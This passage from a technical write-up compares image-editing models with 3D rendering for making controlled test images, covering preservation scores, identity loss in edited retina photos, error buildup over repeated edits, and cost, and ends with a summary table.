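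Current general editors are better at preserving content. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on long instructions with several requirements. A language model checked each requirement, then scored preservation from 0 to 5. Seedream-5.0-Pro averaged 4.08, GPT-Image-2 4.05 and Nano-Banana-Pro 3.75. A version of HunyuanImage-3.0 scored highest, at 4.18, but it often did not complete requested changes to an action or interaction. An editor can score well on preservation by changing too little, so an experimenter should also check that the intended factor changed.

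High overall scores also hid specific failures. Of 644 GPT-Image-2 pictures that scored at least 4 overall, 315 (49%) had failed badly on at least one requirement. One editor gave a pair of boots a silver finish but left a ceramic ornament unchanged, yet got full marks for preservation and visual quality. Instructions to change only one factor should be easier to follow. But a language model assigns the scores, and it may miss barely visible differences like those that sometimes caused strong reactions in the curve detectors described earlier.

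The subject's identity can be especially hard to preserve when editing an image. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) edited medical photographs of the retina and found that stronger edits preserved less of the eye's identity, and that even minor edits could lose much of it. When the researchers chose one method's settings only for realism and successful editing, readers judged the edited image to show a different eye more often than the same eye. For two other methods, readers judged edited pairs about as well as they judged pairs of real photographs. In images for testing unit 217, the equivalent failure would be a different dog appearing on each surface.

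Errors also build up when an editor works on its own output. *ACEdit* (2026) applied ten edits in a row and scored the result from 1 to 5, with higher scores for fewer unrequested changes. Its proposed method scored 3.85, and the editor that method builds on scored 3.03. An experimenter can avoid this buildup by making each level directly from the original picture, instead of turning grass into tiles and then tiles into sand.

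### Cost and choice of method

Rendering takes more preparation, but each image then takes little time. *PUG* needed about one second per image once the scene was ready. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to make small local changes to photographs. It succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, which took 16.94 hours with two processes and cost about 643 yuan (roughly $90). That is 12 seconds per attempt and 0.15 yuan per successful edit. A renderer at PUG's speed would produce 4,396 images in 73 minutes. But these edits started from many different photographs, and building a 3D scene for each one would have taken far longer than editing it. Generated images also need checks for leakage, which add more work.

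The two methods combine well for background swaps. An experimenter can render the dog once, generate the backgrounds with a diffusion model, and paste the same dog pixels onto each one. Xiao and colleagues built part of their training data in a similar way. The dog stays identical across images, but its lighting may not match the background, so it makes sense to repeat the most important comparisons in a full 3D scene.

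| Purpose | Rendering | Diffusion | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric tuning, such as yaw or light direction | exact, repeatable steps | large errors, or sliders without units | rendering |
| Rare concepts | needs a suitable mesh | needs only a description | diffusion, with several seeds and a check of each picture |
| Background swaps | keeps the object's geometry exact, but needs environments | offers many backgrounds, but may alter the object | one rendered object on generated backgrounds |
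| Materials | sets colour and roughness in numbers on an unchanged shape | offers many realistic surfaces, but may miss a part or alter the shape | rendering for a graded series, a hybrid for realistic surfaces that are hard to model |
| Cost | long preparation, then about a second per image | little preparation, then about 12 seconds per attempt plus checks | rendering for long series, diffusion for a few pictures each of many subjects |
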